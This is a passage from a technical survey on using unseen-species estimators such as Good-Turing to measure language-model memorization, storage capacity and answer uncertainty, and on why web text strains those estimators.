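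The estimate from the first billion tokens was about 3.6 million strings for GPT-Neo 6B, but a sample about 500 times as large contained more than 30 million. No method has a general guarantee when the extrapolation factor is far above the natural logarithm of the sample size, which is about 15 for the roughly 2.2 million copied tokens in the first sample. The estimate settled only after the model had produced about 500 million copied strings. The published figures may also be low because Nasr and colleagues describe stopping the simulation after 10 million generations.

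They treat the result as a lower bound, and for all nine models it was higher than the estimates from Chao1 and two related methods. But lower bounds can't show which model memorized more, and all four methods gave a higher estimate for Pythia 1.4B than for GPT-Neo 6B. The strings also overlap, which breaks the assumption of independent draws. A copied passage of 60 tokens contains 11 different strings of 50 tokens, and a passage of 1,000 tokens contains 951, so a single passage can add many new strings at once.

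Nasr and colleagues also extracted more than 10,000 training passages from a deployed chat model, so post-training had not erased what the model had memorized.

### Checking passages one by one

A researcher who has the training text can give the model the tokens before a passage and check whether it continues correctly, instead of waiting for the passage to appear in sampled output. Nasr and colleagues compared this test with their own sampling on 16,647 passages, using GPT-Neo 6B. The model completed 5,010 of the passages, but only 1,799 of those appeared in several hundred billion tokens of sampled output. The output also contained 618 passages that the model had failed to complete.

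Treating the two tests as two catches of fish gives an estimate of about 6,730 memorized passages, 1,100 more than the two tests found together. This is probably still too low, because both tests find passages more easily when the training text contains many copies of them. The tested passages were evidently not typical of the training text, since the model completed 30% of them, compared with the usual 1% or so.

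The continuation test gives a yes or no, and it can miss a passage that the model would produce one time in ten. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) uses a probability instead. The model computes the probability p of the whole continuation in a single pass over the text, without generating anything. The chance of seeing the continuation at least once in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula as for catching a species. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 90%, the whole continuation has a probability of about 0.5%, and a 95% chance of seeing it takes about 580 tries.

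Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) applied this measure to 200 books and 14 models in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They took a 50-token prompt starting every ten characters in each book, and counted the next 50 tokens as memorized if the model's probability of producing them was at least 0.1%. Most models had memorized little or nothing of most books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* so thoroughly that the first few words were enough to extract a nearly perfect copy of the whole book. An average over all the training text would not reveal such a case.

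A model can correctly continue some text it has never seen, so its matches on training text need to be compared with its matches on text it can't have memorized. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* for OLMo 2 32B, whose training text is public. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training text and 5,000 from entries dated after the training text ended, and had the model continue each one by always choosing the most probable token.

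| Length of continuation | Training passages reproduced | False-positive rate, from newer passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

About a quarter of the short matches would therefore have occurred without memorization. For the longer matches, the false-positive rate comes from a single match, which turned out to involve text from the model's training data.

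Estimating a share from a random sample is ordinary survey work, so the unseen-species problem doesn't arise. With 5,000 random passages, the 0.74% rate has a margin of error of about a quarter of a percentage point, but it applies only to Wikipedia, one model and one test. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) mentions earlier estimates ranging from 0.1% to 10% of training sequences.

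For books, Cooper and colleagues set a threshold for each title using a newer book by the same author. They removed quotations of older works from the newer book, then took the highest probability that Llama 3.1 70B gave to any remaining passage. The thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear within 100,000 tries. Allowing up to five changed tokens raises the second figure to 18.7%. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) also studies this looser criterion.

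A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ tries to appear. At a thousand tries a second, this is nearly seven times the age of the universe, so counting outputs could not show that the model had memorized it. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a passage extractably memorized only if it meets the threshold and is also nearly certain to appear within a stated number of tries. A total count of memorized passages, like a count of the theorems a model can name, means little without the sample size.

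Checking passages directly can detect memorization only of text the researcher already has. It also requires access to the model's token probabilities. A low probability after one prompt doesn't show that the model hasn't memorized the passage, since another prompt might lead the model to produce it.

### A limit in bits

A different approach measures how much information a model can hold, rather than testing for particular passages. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so writing it down at 11 bits per token takes 64 × 11 = 704 bits. A model that gives a string probability q can encode it in −log₂ q bits. If a trained model can encode a string in only 100 bits, it must have stored the other 604.

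As Morris and colleagues used more strings, the total number of bits stored across all strings rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, for models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

If the figure holds for much larger models, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters can store about 29 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits for each of the 15 trillion tokens in its training text. Suppose that memorizing a 50-token passage takes 150 bits beyond what the model could have predicted anyway. Even if the model stored nothing else, it would have room for only about 190 million such passages, or 0.06% of the text. It could still complete a larger share of the text, because storing a licence once would let it complete every copy, even if there were a million.

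The constant depends on what the model has to store. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) compares earlier measurements, including two for facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adds one for random labels:

| Material stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|
| Random strings | about 3.6 |
| Facts, each seen 1,000 times | about 2 |
| Facts, each seen 100 times | about 1 |
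| Random labels | about 0.78 |

These are also lower bounds, since longer or better training might store more. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured memorization in small add-on modules that adapt an existing model. The result was zero for some of its largest datasets, because the measure excludes strings that a module has only partly learned.

A capacity figure can rule out that a model contains its whole training text, but it can't show which passages the model contains. It also doesn't show how much of the capacity is used for wording and how much for general patterns.

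### Why low error can require memorizing singletons

With so little room, storing something that appears only once may seem wasteful. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proved that it can be necessary for low error. In the simplest version, a program must learn a label for each of many kinds from n labelled examples. No rule connects the labels, so the program can learn one only by memorizing it. It doesn't know how common any particular kind is. Feldman's theorem implies that, on average,

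error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (number of singletons whose labels the program gets wrong),

where τ is the expected probability of a kind that has appeared once.

Both parts of this formula come from the table of counts. The Good-Turing estimate of the total probability of unseen kinds is f1/n, and even the best program has to guess their labels. The corrected count for a singleton is 2f2/f1, so τ is about 2f2/(f1n). A program that memorizes none of the f1 singletons therefore has to guess on an additional fraction f1 × τ, or about 2f2/n, of future cases.

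Feldman gives an example with 50,000 kinds that follow Zipf's law, 50,000 examples and ten equally common labels. About 17% of the examples are singletons, so f1/n, the estimated share of future cases from unseen kinds, is also about 17%. A model can only guess the labels of those cases, and a guess is wrong nine times in ten, so the lowest achievable error is about 15%. Each singleton's kind has an expected probability of 0.47/n, so together these kinds account for about 8% of future cases. Guessing on those too adds about seven percentage points of error.

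The program can't reduce this burden by memorizing only the useful singletons, because it can't identify them from a single appearance. Some singletons have a probability near 1/n and may well come up again, while others are so rare that they almost never will.

Memorizing singletons barely reduces error when all of them are extremely rare. After 1,000 observations from the lopsided population in the first section, a program would have seen about ten singletons. The missing mass is about 1%, but each singleton has a probability of only one in a million, so ignoring all ten adds at most 0.001 percentage points of error. Feldman proves that the added error is negligible in general when no kinds have probabilities around 1/n.

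Some evidence comes from training methods that protect privacy by limiting each example's influence, which also keeps models from memorizing individual labels. Feldman cites image classifiers that scored 98% and 82.7% on two benchmarks with such a method, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% without it. Classifiers trained this way err mainly on unusual images.

The theorem is about labels, though, and a label contains much less information than a passage. A model that learns a birthday from a single obituary has to store the date but not the wording, so recalling facts is a separate question from copying text. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes a later theorem that a program must store more information about its singletons than their labels, but says it is unclear how far such results apply to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data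 Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorizing rare examples can also help a model combine their features in new ways.

### Repeated passages

The passages models reproduce are mostly ones with many copies in the training text, which may seem odd if singletons are what a model needs to memorize. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) searched the full training text of three open models for everything the models generated. With no prompt, 41.4% of outputs from OLMo 3 32B contained a copied span of at least 50 tokens. They inspected 100 of these matches, and 72 were coding exercises or other code. Comma, a smaller model, mostly reproduced licences, code and web-page templates. The opening of a long copied span typically occurred dozens of times in OLMo 3's training text.

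Morris and colleagues removed all duplicates from a large collection of web text and trained models on it. As the training set grew, the models completed a smaller share of the training passages, until the share was almost the same as for unseen passages. Morris and colleagues conclude that all the remaining successes came from generalization. Cooper and colleagues object that some of the supposedly unseen passages may have had near-copies in the training text, and that another test could detect memorization that this one missed.

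None of this contradicts Feldman's theorem, which implies only that a program that fails to learn from singletons will make more errors. Singletons can still be hard to store and unlikely to appear in a model's output. Feldman's singletons also occur once in the training data, while those in Nasr and colleagues' extrapolation occur once in a model's output and can have a thousand copies in the training text.

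Models sometimes copy text that occurs only once in their training data. When Barmina and colleagues gave Comma the openings of training documents, 13.6% of its outputs contained a copied span of at least 50 tokens, and 5.1% contained such a span that occurs only once in the training text. The second figure may be too high, because exact matching treats a licence with one changed name as unique. Programs for removing duplicates have the same problem.

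## Can a few answers show how unsure a model is?

Counting the theorems a model can name takes hundreds of thousands of answers, but someone deciding whether to trust a single answer can usually collect only five or ten. A common approach is to ask the model the same question several times and check whether its answers agree. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known version. It looks for *confabulations*, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, like the three different birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai.

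The method groups the answers by meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, and another language model usually makes that judgment. The *semantic entropy* measures how spread out the answers are over the groups. It is the entropy of their distribution, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers with a given meaning. It is zero if all the answers mean the same thing, and ln k if there are k equally common meanings.

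Suppose a model answers a question about someone's birthday ten times. It gives one date four times, another twice, and four others once each. The entropy is

0.4 ln 2.5 + 0.2 ln 5 + 0.4 ln 10 = 1.61,

the same as for five equally common dates. Now suppose that the model's actual probabilities are 25% and 15% for the two repeated dates and 5% for each of twelve others. The true entropy is then 2.43. The simple calculation is too low because it gives zero probability to the eight dates that didn't come up. In fact, no sample of ten could have given the right figure, because the entropy of ten answers can't exceed ln 10, or 2.30.

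Four of the ten answers are singletons, so f1/n is 40% and the Good-Turing coverage is 60%. The estimate is exactly right here, since the eight unseen dates have a total probability of 40%. Dividing the six dates seen by the coverage gives a corrected total of ten. This is closer to the true total of 14 but still too low, as the corrected total usually is when some kinds are much rarer than others.

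Anne Chao and Tsung-Jen Shen published a similar correction for entropy in 2003. It multiplies each observed share by the coverage, which lowers each singleton's share from 10% to 6%. It then divides each date's contribution by the chance that a sample of ten would include that date. For a singleton this chance is 46%, so each one counts as about two dates. The corrected entropy is 2.18.

The correction can also overshoot. The same ten answers could have come from a model that gives the two repeated dates probabilities of 40% and 20%, and eight other dates 5% each. The true entropy would then be 1.89, and the corrected figure would be too high by about as much as the simple one is too low.

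### Better estimates of entropy, similar detection of errors

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, tried to improve the corrected number of meanings, which they call the *semantic alphabet size*. Dividing by the coverage fails when all the answers differ, because the coverage is then zero, and changes nothing when there are no singletons. They therefore combined it with an existing graph-based estimate, in which each answer is a point and the link between two answers is stronger the more likely they are to imply each other. If the answers form separate groups with perfect links inside them, the graph estimate equals the number of groups. Partial links give fractional values, which can be lower than the number of meanings already seen.

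Their *hybrid* estimate is the larger of the Good-Turing and graph estimates, or the graph estimate alone if every answer is different. They divide the number of meanings seen by this estimate to get a new coverage, which they put into Chao and Shen's formula.

They tested this on five models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters and four sets of questions, using the entropy of 100 answers as the reference. With ten answers, the hybrid method had the lowest error in all 20 combinations of model and question set. On the biomedical questions of BioASQ, it reduced the typical error from about 1.3–1.4 to 0.8–0.9. The reference may be too low, since even 100 answers can miss rare meanings.

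Detecting wrong answers is a different task, because it requires only that wrong answers tend to get higher scores than right ones. The usual measure, called AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. McCabe and colleagues used it to rank 11 methods, with these 95% confidence intervals for seven of them:

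| Method | Possible ranks |
|---|---|
| Graph estimate of the number of meanings | 1–3 |
| Hybrid estimate of the number of meanings | 1–4 |
| Entropy with the hybrid correction | 4–5 |
| Entropy with Chao and Shen's correction | 7–11 |
| Entropy without correction | 7–11 |
| Good-Turing estimate of the number of meanings | 7–11 |
| Number of meanings seen | 7–11 |

The hybrid correction clearly improves on plain entropy, but the Good-Turing correction alone makes no measurable difference. The improvement seems to come from the graph, which also reflects how similar the answers are.

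The small number of possible results helps explain this. Five answers can divide into groups in only seven ways:

| Group sizes | f1/n | Meanings seen | Good-Turing number of meanings | Plain entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3, 2 | 0% | 2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 4, 1 | 20% | 2 | 2.5 | 0.50 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 20% | 3 | 3.75 | 1.05 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 40% | 3 | 5 | 0.95 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 60% | 4 | 10 | 1.33 |
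| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 100% | 5 | undefined | 1.61 |

With five answers, the estimated missing mass has only five possible values. The Good-Turing correction raises the counts of meanings but keeps them in the same order, apart from breaking ties. With ten answers, it changes the order in only a few cases.

An estimate of zero is also very imprecise. If a model gives the same answer five times, the chance that its next answer will be different could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. After ten identical answers, the chance could still be as high as 26%.

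*SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) presents a more accurate way to estimate entropy from small samples. The method starts with a trial value for the missing mass, uses it to assign probabilities to the seen and unseen kinds, and calculates how much mass a sample would then miss on average. It adjusts the trial value until it matches that average. In simulations with ten observations of 20 to 50 equally common kinds, the typical error was 0.49, compared with 0.73 for Chao and Shen's formula and 1.39 for plain entropy. On language models' answers to questions, SENECA and Chao and Shen's formula both detected errors better than plain entropy, but the overall scores of these two methods differed by less than 0.001.

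### SHADE

*Mind the Unseen Mass* (Pan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces SHADE, which combines Good-Turing coverage with a graph in a different way. SHADE uses the coverage to choose how to combine the Good-Turing estimate with a smoother graph-based count. When coverage is high, it takes a weighted average that favours the Good-Turing estimate. When coverage is low, it uses a value close to the larger of the two. It then makes a small correction for sample size and calculates an entropy as Chao and Shen do.

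Pan and colleagues compared the estimated numbers of meanings with the number found in 100 answers, then measured how well each method detected errors on four sets of questions:

| Answers | Average error, meanings seen | Average error, hybrid | Average error, SHADE | Detection, plain entropy | Detection, SHADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.18 | 3.52 | 2.86 | 0.671 | 0.694 |
| 8 | 3.83 | 3.22 | 2.83 | 0.703 | 0.709 |
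| 10 | 3.65 | 3.06 | 3.01 | 0.705 | 0.694 |

SHADE's advantage in detection shrinks at eight answers, and at ten plain entropy does better, though SHADE still estimates the number of meanings more accurately. The results also include a separate score for "discrete semantic entropy", which Pan and colleagues define as the same calculation as plain entropy. That score is 0.03 to 0.09 lower than plain entropy's, a larger gap than SHADE's best advantage. Some other detail of the procedure therefore matters more than the correction for unseen meanings.

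SHADE's version of Good-Turing also uses f2, and its formula gives odd results for very small samples. With five answers, each singleton adds about 6.5 percentage points to the missing mass, but each meaning seen twice adds about 26.6. Five different answers therefore give a missing mass of 33%, while five answers in groups of two, two and one give 60%, even though the second sample should have less missing mass.

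### When to stop asking

Asking every question ten times is wasteful if some need only three answers. In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) keep asking each question until their estimate of the entropy is precise enough. They start from a prior belief about the number of meanings, learned from other questions, and also use the probability the model gives each answer. Their method detected errors as well as Farquhar and colleagues' method with 59% as many answers.

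Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, instead ask how much one more answer would reduce the missing mass. The expected reduction after n answers is

Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ − Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹ = Σ p²(1 − p)ⁿ.

The expected number of meanings that appear exactly twice in n + 2 answers is (n + 2)(n + 1)/2 times this sum, so the reduction is about 2f2/n². In the birthday example, one date appeared twice in ten answers, so another answer should lower the missing mass by about two percentage points.

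Their principle is to keep asking while this figure is above a threshold. They choose the threshold to keep the average number of answers within a budget. The figure is low when nearly every answer is the same, because little remains to be found. It is also low when nearly every answer is different, because each new answer reveals only a tiny part of what is missing. The extra answers therefore go to questions between these extremes. But f2 is always zero after the first answer, and Noorani and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are noisy with very few answers.

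They then use *conformal prediction*, a method that produces a set of possible answers with a guaranteed chance of including the right one. The right answer may not be in the sample, so the set can also include an "everything else" option. Each sampled answer gets a score of one minus its estimated probability. "Everything else" gets two minus the estimated missing mass, so it is added to the set only after all the sampled answers.

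The guarantee comes from calibration questions with known answers. Suppose there are 99 such questions and the target is 90%. For each one, the method records the score of the right answer, or of "everything else" if the right answer is not in the sample. The threshold is the 90th lowest of these scores, and the set for a new question contains every option that scores at or below the threshold. If the new question is of the same type as the others, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks, so the set has at least a 90% chance of containing the right answer or "everything else".

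The guarantee holds even if the Good-Turing estimates are poor, but poor estimates make "everything else" appear more often. It holds on average across questions, not necessarily for each one.

Noorani and colleagues compared their method with two earlier ones, CLM and SCOPE-Gen, after adding the extra option to both. These are the shares of sets that contained "everything else":

| Task and target | Noorani and colleagues | CLM | SCOPE-Gen |
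|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric shapes, 60% | 7% | 40% | 38% |
| Geometric shapes, 90% | 76% | 77% | 93% |
| Arithmetic, 95% | 16% | 70% | 61% |
| Dates, 70% | 25% | 32% | 51% |
| Dates, 90% | 72% | 63% | 92% |

The new method came within about a percentage point of every target. CLM's lower figure for dates at the 90% target is misleading because its sets included the right answer or the "everything else" option only 84% of the time. The improvement is large for arithmetic, but at the 90% target on the other two tasks, about three-quarters of the sets contain "everything else" and so rule out very little.

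### The same wrong answer every time

If a model gives the same false answer ten times, there are no singletons, the estimated coverage is 100% and the entropy is zero. Neither Chao and Shen's correction nor SENECA changes this. The estimate may even be accurate, because the model's next answer will probably be the same. But it describes only the answers the model is likely to give, which may not include the correct one.

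The conformal guarantee still holds in such cases, but the sets can become less informative. If the answers to a calibration question are all the same and wrong, "everything else" gets the highest possible score, two. When this happens for ten or more of the 99 questions in the example, the threshold rises to two and every set includes "everything else".

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how badly semantic entropy detects these errors. They called a model's wrong answer *self-consistent* if it was the model's most probable answer and 15 random answers all had the same meaning. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, the detection score was 0.88 for other errors but 0.46 for self-consistent ones, slightly worse than chance. Larger models made far fewer of the other errors, but about as many self-consistent ones or slightly more.

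Post-training can make a model repeat itself more often. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, asked Qwen3-14B questions about common misconceptions, ten times each. All ten answers had the same meaning for 1% of the questions with the base model and 28.5% with the post-trained version. Other post-trained models had much lower rates, 5.5% for Llama 3.2 3B and 1% for Mistral-7B, so the effect depends heavily on the model and how its developers trained it.

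Reasoning before answering can also concentrate a model's errors on the same wrong answers. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in two sizes of Qwen3 without changing the models' weights. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question matched more often with reasoning on. For the smaller model on a set of mathematics problems, the probability of a match rose from 38% to 51%. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, so a user would not necessarily see more repeated errors in total.

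A second model can help detect self-consistent errors, because different models seldom make the same mistake. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues trained a detector on the internal activity of both the answering model and a second model reading its answer. For Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, adding Llama 3.1 70B as the second model raised the detection score on these errors from 0.83 to 0.88.

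Mistakes in grouping answers can hide repetition or create it. When all the answers to a question meant the same thing, McCabe and colleagues' grouping method agreed with a human on 89% of pairs. For samples of ten answers, that error rate is equivalent to wrongly putting one answer in a group of its own in about half of the samples. One such answer raises the estimated missing mass from zero to 10% and the corrected number of meanings from 1 to 2.2. In a larger set of Liu's results, the share of questions whose answers were all grouped under one meaning was 40% when the grouping relied on shared word pairs and 79% when it used a numerical measure of similarity in meaning.

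Even with perfect grouping, varied answers can all be correct. McCabe and colleagues included questions such as "Name a continent", to which a model could give seven different correct answers.

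## Which assumptions fail for text gathered from the web?

The floor on a model's errors depends on its training text, and web text breaks every assumption of the urn model. Words and facts come in bursts, many pages are copies of others, the distribution changes, and it is often unclear whether two passages state the same fact. Some of these failures lower the Good-Turing estimate and others raise it, so no single correction can fix them all.

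### Words and facts come in bursts

The University of Pennsylvania notes warn that the estimate can fail for animals that travel in herds, and words cluster in much the same way. A surname that appears in a news story usually appears again a few lines later. The surname then no longer counts as a singleton, but the repeat gives almost no information about which names other stories contain.

*Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) analyses an extreme case, the sticky sequence, which at each step repeats its last item with probability 1 − p and otherwise draws a fresh item from a fixed distribution. An item is a singleton only if it came from a fresh draw, another fresh draw followed it, and no other draw produced the same kind. If every kind is rare, the expected f1/n is therefore about p² times the missing mass.

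In one of their simulations, p is one half and there are 1.2 equally common kinds for every observation. The missing mass is then about 66%, and the chance that the next item is new is about 33%, because half of the time the sequence repeats itself. But f1/n is only about 16%. The error was just as large for longer sequences with proportionally more kinds.

Their remedy modifies Good-Turing, which sets aside an observation and checks whether its kind appears anywhere else in the sample. The *windowed* version ignores a window of neighbouring observations when it checks, so a name that appears five times in one story and nowhere else still counts as new. The window has to be longer than the *mixing time* T, roughly the number of steps after which the current item no longer affects what comes next. Pananjady and colleagues prove that the average squared error for a sequence of n items is then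 at most about T/n, apart from a constant and a logarithmic factor, and that no method can do much better. The sequence is therefore worth about n/T independent draws.

For a web corpus, this loss of sample size hardly matters. If T were 1,000 words, a trillion words would still count as a billion draws. The bias is more serious because p² doesn't depend on n, so more text won't remove it.

Real prose is much less sticky than the simulation. Pananjady and colleagues took passages of 600 to 19,200 consecutive words from *A Tale of Two Cities* and estimated how much of the novel's vocabulary, weighted by frequency, each passage lacked. The true figure fell from about 45% for the shortest passages to about 10% for the longest, and all the window lengths they tried gave similar errors. However, they compared each passage only with the novel it came from, so they didn't test a change of author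 or subject.

The Pennsylvania conversations did move between speakers and subjects. After 200,000 words, the next 100,000 contained 6% more new words than predicted, and after 300,000 they contained 10% more. Beyond ten million words, the estimate fell short by an average of 7.8 new words per 100,000, when it was still at least 80.

Facts probably come in larger bursts than words, since the same actor's birthday may appear on every page of a fan site. A sensible window for facts is a whole website, so that a fact counts as a singleton if it appears on only one site.

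### Copies and their removal

Suppose a crawl, the automated collection of web pages, finds ten documents that each give one person's birthday. Four give Ada's, two give Ben's, two give Carla's, and Dev and Elif have one each. Two of the documents about Ada are verbatim copies of a third, and one of those about Carla is a verbatim copy of the other. The developer can treat this collection in several ways:

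| Treatment | Documents | Singletons | f1/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Add a mirror site that copies the pages about Dev and Elif | 12 | 0 | 0% |
| Remove verbatim copies | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| Keep one document per person | 5 | 5 | 100% |

The estimate ranges from 0% to 100%, even though the world and the set of people whose birthdays appear in the text stay the same. Copying turns singletons into repeats, which lowers the estimate, and removing copies raises it.

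The third treatment is best if copying does not depend on which facts a page contains, because a copy is then not a new draw. The fourth goes too far because it deletes the repetition that the estimate relies on, so it would give 100% for any collection.

But people may copy pages about famous people more often than other pages. The copies are then evidence of how often a fact appears in the world's text, and deleting them makes the missing mass of that text look too large. The developer has to decide whether the estimate covers everything on the web or only what people wrote independently.

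A window doesn't help much with copying, because copies on mirror sites can appear anywhere in a crawl, and developers often shuffle documents before training, which scatters the copies further. Finding them requires comparing the documents themselves.

### A distribution that changes

Developers filter their crawls and mix sources in chosen proportions, so the singletons reflect the mixture rather than the questions people will ask. Suppose a training text lacks 10% of the facts in encyclopedia articles and 60% of those in forum posts, weighted by how often each fact comes up. If articles make up 90% of the training text and the two sources share no facts, its missing mass is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 60% = 15%. If users ask about the two kinds of fact equally often, 35% of their questions concern missing facts. With too many forum posts in the mixture, the missing mass would instead be higher than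 the share of questions about missing facts.

Changes in the world after the crawl only add to the missing mass. If 5% of next year's statements concern events that happen after the crawl, the missing mass for that year is at least 5%, no matter how few singletons the text contains. Church and Gale found a milder form of this problem in news text, where two half-years were quite different samples.

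Text written by language models adds a feedback loop, because a model's output can become part of the next model's training text. Avestimehr and colleagues describe a simple version in which each round of retraining multiplies the probability of every item the model has already found by a constant, then rescales. If the constant is two, then after ten rounds an item found in the first round is 1,024 times as probable as an undiscovered item that started with the same probability. A sample from the tenth model might then contain almost no singletons, even if most true items were still undiscovered.

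Pulling each new model back toward the original distribution prevents this. If λ is the strength of the pull, the advantage in this example cannot exceed a factor of 2^(1/λ), which is four when λ is one half. This is a mathematical model of retraining, and Avestimehr and colleagues don't claim that it describes neural networks in detail.

### What counts as one fact

The same birthday can appear as "born on 3 May 1970", as "3/5/70", or in a sentence about a party. A program that fails to match these wordings counts too many singletons, as it does when it fails to match different wordings of a model's answer. A program that confuses two people who share a name counts too few.

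Errors matter more as a corpus grows. A program that garbles 1% of statements, each in a different way, adds about one percentage point to f1/n at any corpus size, while the true missing mass keeps shrinking. By the end of the Pennsylvania transcripts, singletons made up 0.08% of the 23.7 million words. If one word in 2,000 had been a typing error that occurred nowhere else, errors would account for more than half of those singletons. The estimate would still correctly predict how often a new string of letters appears, but most of the new strings would not be words.

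False statements cause the same problem. If three websites each published one of DeepSeek-V3's three wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, a program that collected birthdays would find three new singletons. Each person has 364 possible wrong birthdays, so machine-written errors can keep adding new "facts" for a very long time. Kalai and Vempala avoided this problem by assuming that the training text contains no falsehoods.

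### Tails that never end

A long enough tail of rare kinds causes difficulty even if the draws are independent and free of errors. *Rare Probability Estimation under Regularly Varying Heavy Tails* (Ohannessian and Dahleh, 2012) studies distributions in which the number of kinds with probability at least x grows like x^(−α) as x shrinks, apart from a factor that changes slowly. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, and a larger α means a heavier tail. Zipf's law is an example if probability falls faster than one over the rank.

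For large samples from such a distribution, the table of counts takes a regular form:

- The number of kinds seen grows like n^α, without limit.
- Singletons make up a fraction α of the kinds seen.
- The missing mass shrinks like n^(α − 1).

If α is one half, a hundred times as much text contains ten times as many kinds and has a tenth of the missing mass; half of the kinds seen are singletons, however much text is gathered.

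Richness is infinite under such a law, so the usual estimates of it mean little. In the limit, f2/f1 is (1 − α)/2, so Chao's formula puts the number of unseen kinds at α/(1 − α) times the number seen. When α is one half, the formula always gives a list that is half complete, whether it has a thousand kinds or a billion. The number of facts about living people is finite, so a real tail must end somewhere, but the counts may not show where.

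The same proportions make the corrected count r\* equal to r − α. This helps explain why subtracting a constant from every count worked so well in Kneser-Ney smoothing, and Ohannessian and Dahleh identify the best constant as α. The proportions can also be used to check whether a text fits a power law. In Shakespeare, the numbers of words used once and twice imply an α of 0.40, the numbers used twice and three times imply 0.42, and singletons make up 46% of the vocabulary. These values are close enough to make a power law plausible over that range.

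### When the missing mass can be estimated

The missing mass is still useful under a power law, and a heavy tail makes it easier to estimate in one respect. The guarantees described earlier limit only the difference between f1/n and the missing mass. When the missing mass is small, that difference can still be large by comparison.

Ohannessian and Dahleh therefore asked when the ratio of the estimate to the true value approaches one. They proved that it does for independent draws from any distribution with such a power-law tail. The number of singletons keeps growing, so chance variation becomes small relative to it.

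It does not for a *geometric* distribution, in which each kind's probability is a fixed fraction of the previous kind's. If each kind is half as probable as the last, a sample contains only about 1.4 singletons on average, however large it is. Some samples have no singletons, so the estimate is zero even though the missing mass is not.

*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) proves that no other estimator can solve this problem for every distribution. The proof starts with levels of probability 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The first level is a single kind. Every later level is split between two kinds, one with a quarter of the level's probability and the other with three-quarters, and the observer doesn't know which is which.

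Suppose a sample contains only the first kind and kind A from the second level. If A has a quarter of its level's mass, the missing mass is 3/16 + 1/4 = 7/16. If A has three-quarters, the missing mass is 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. Any estimator must give the same answer for both populations because the sample is the same, so for one of them it is wrong by at least a sixth of the true value.

Similar samples occur at every later level with at least a fixed positive probability. For any estimator, Mossel and Ohannessian choose the less favourable split at each level. This produces a single distribution for which the estimator keeps failing at ever larger sample sizes. The guaranteed failure rate is only about one in 10,000, and they made no serious attempt to improve it, but it matters because more data never brings it to zero.

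The result is only a limited problem for language. Mossel and Ohannessian cite a theorem that Good-Turing succeeds, in this relative sense, whenever the expected number of singletons grows without limit, as it does under a power law. Estimating the floor on a model's errors also doesn't require relative accuracy. If the missing mass is 20%, an error of one percentage point barely changes the floor. Relative accuracy matters when someone wants to know whether a very small missing mass is 0.01% or 0.02%.

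### Longer predictions from a power law

A power law also extends the range over which one can predict new kinds. Without assumptions, the guarantee fails once the extrapolation factor t approaches ln n. Favaro and Naulet (2021), in *Near-optimal estimation of the unseen under regularly varying tail populations*, estimate α from the sample and use it to predict how the number of kinds grows. They prove that this works until ln t reaches about n^(α/2)/√(ln n). For a million observations and α = 1/2, ignoring constants, the limit on t rises from about 14 to about 5,000.

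They compared their method with the smoothed Good-Toulmin estimators on samples of 1,000 from a Zipf distribution with α = 0.8:

| Extrapolation factor, t | New kinds, on average | Typical error, power law | Typical error, best smoothed Good-Toulmin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1,741 | 3% | 4% |
| 2 | 3,025 | 3% | 20% |
| 10 | 12,483 | 3% | 76% |
| 40 | 39,783 | 3% | 97% |

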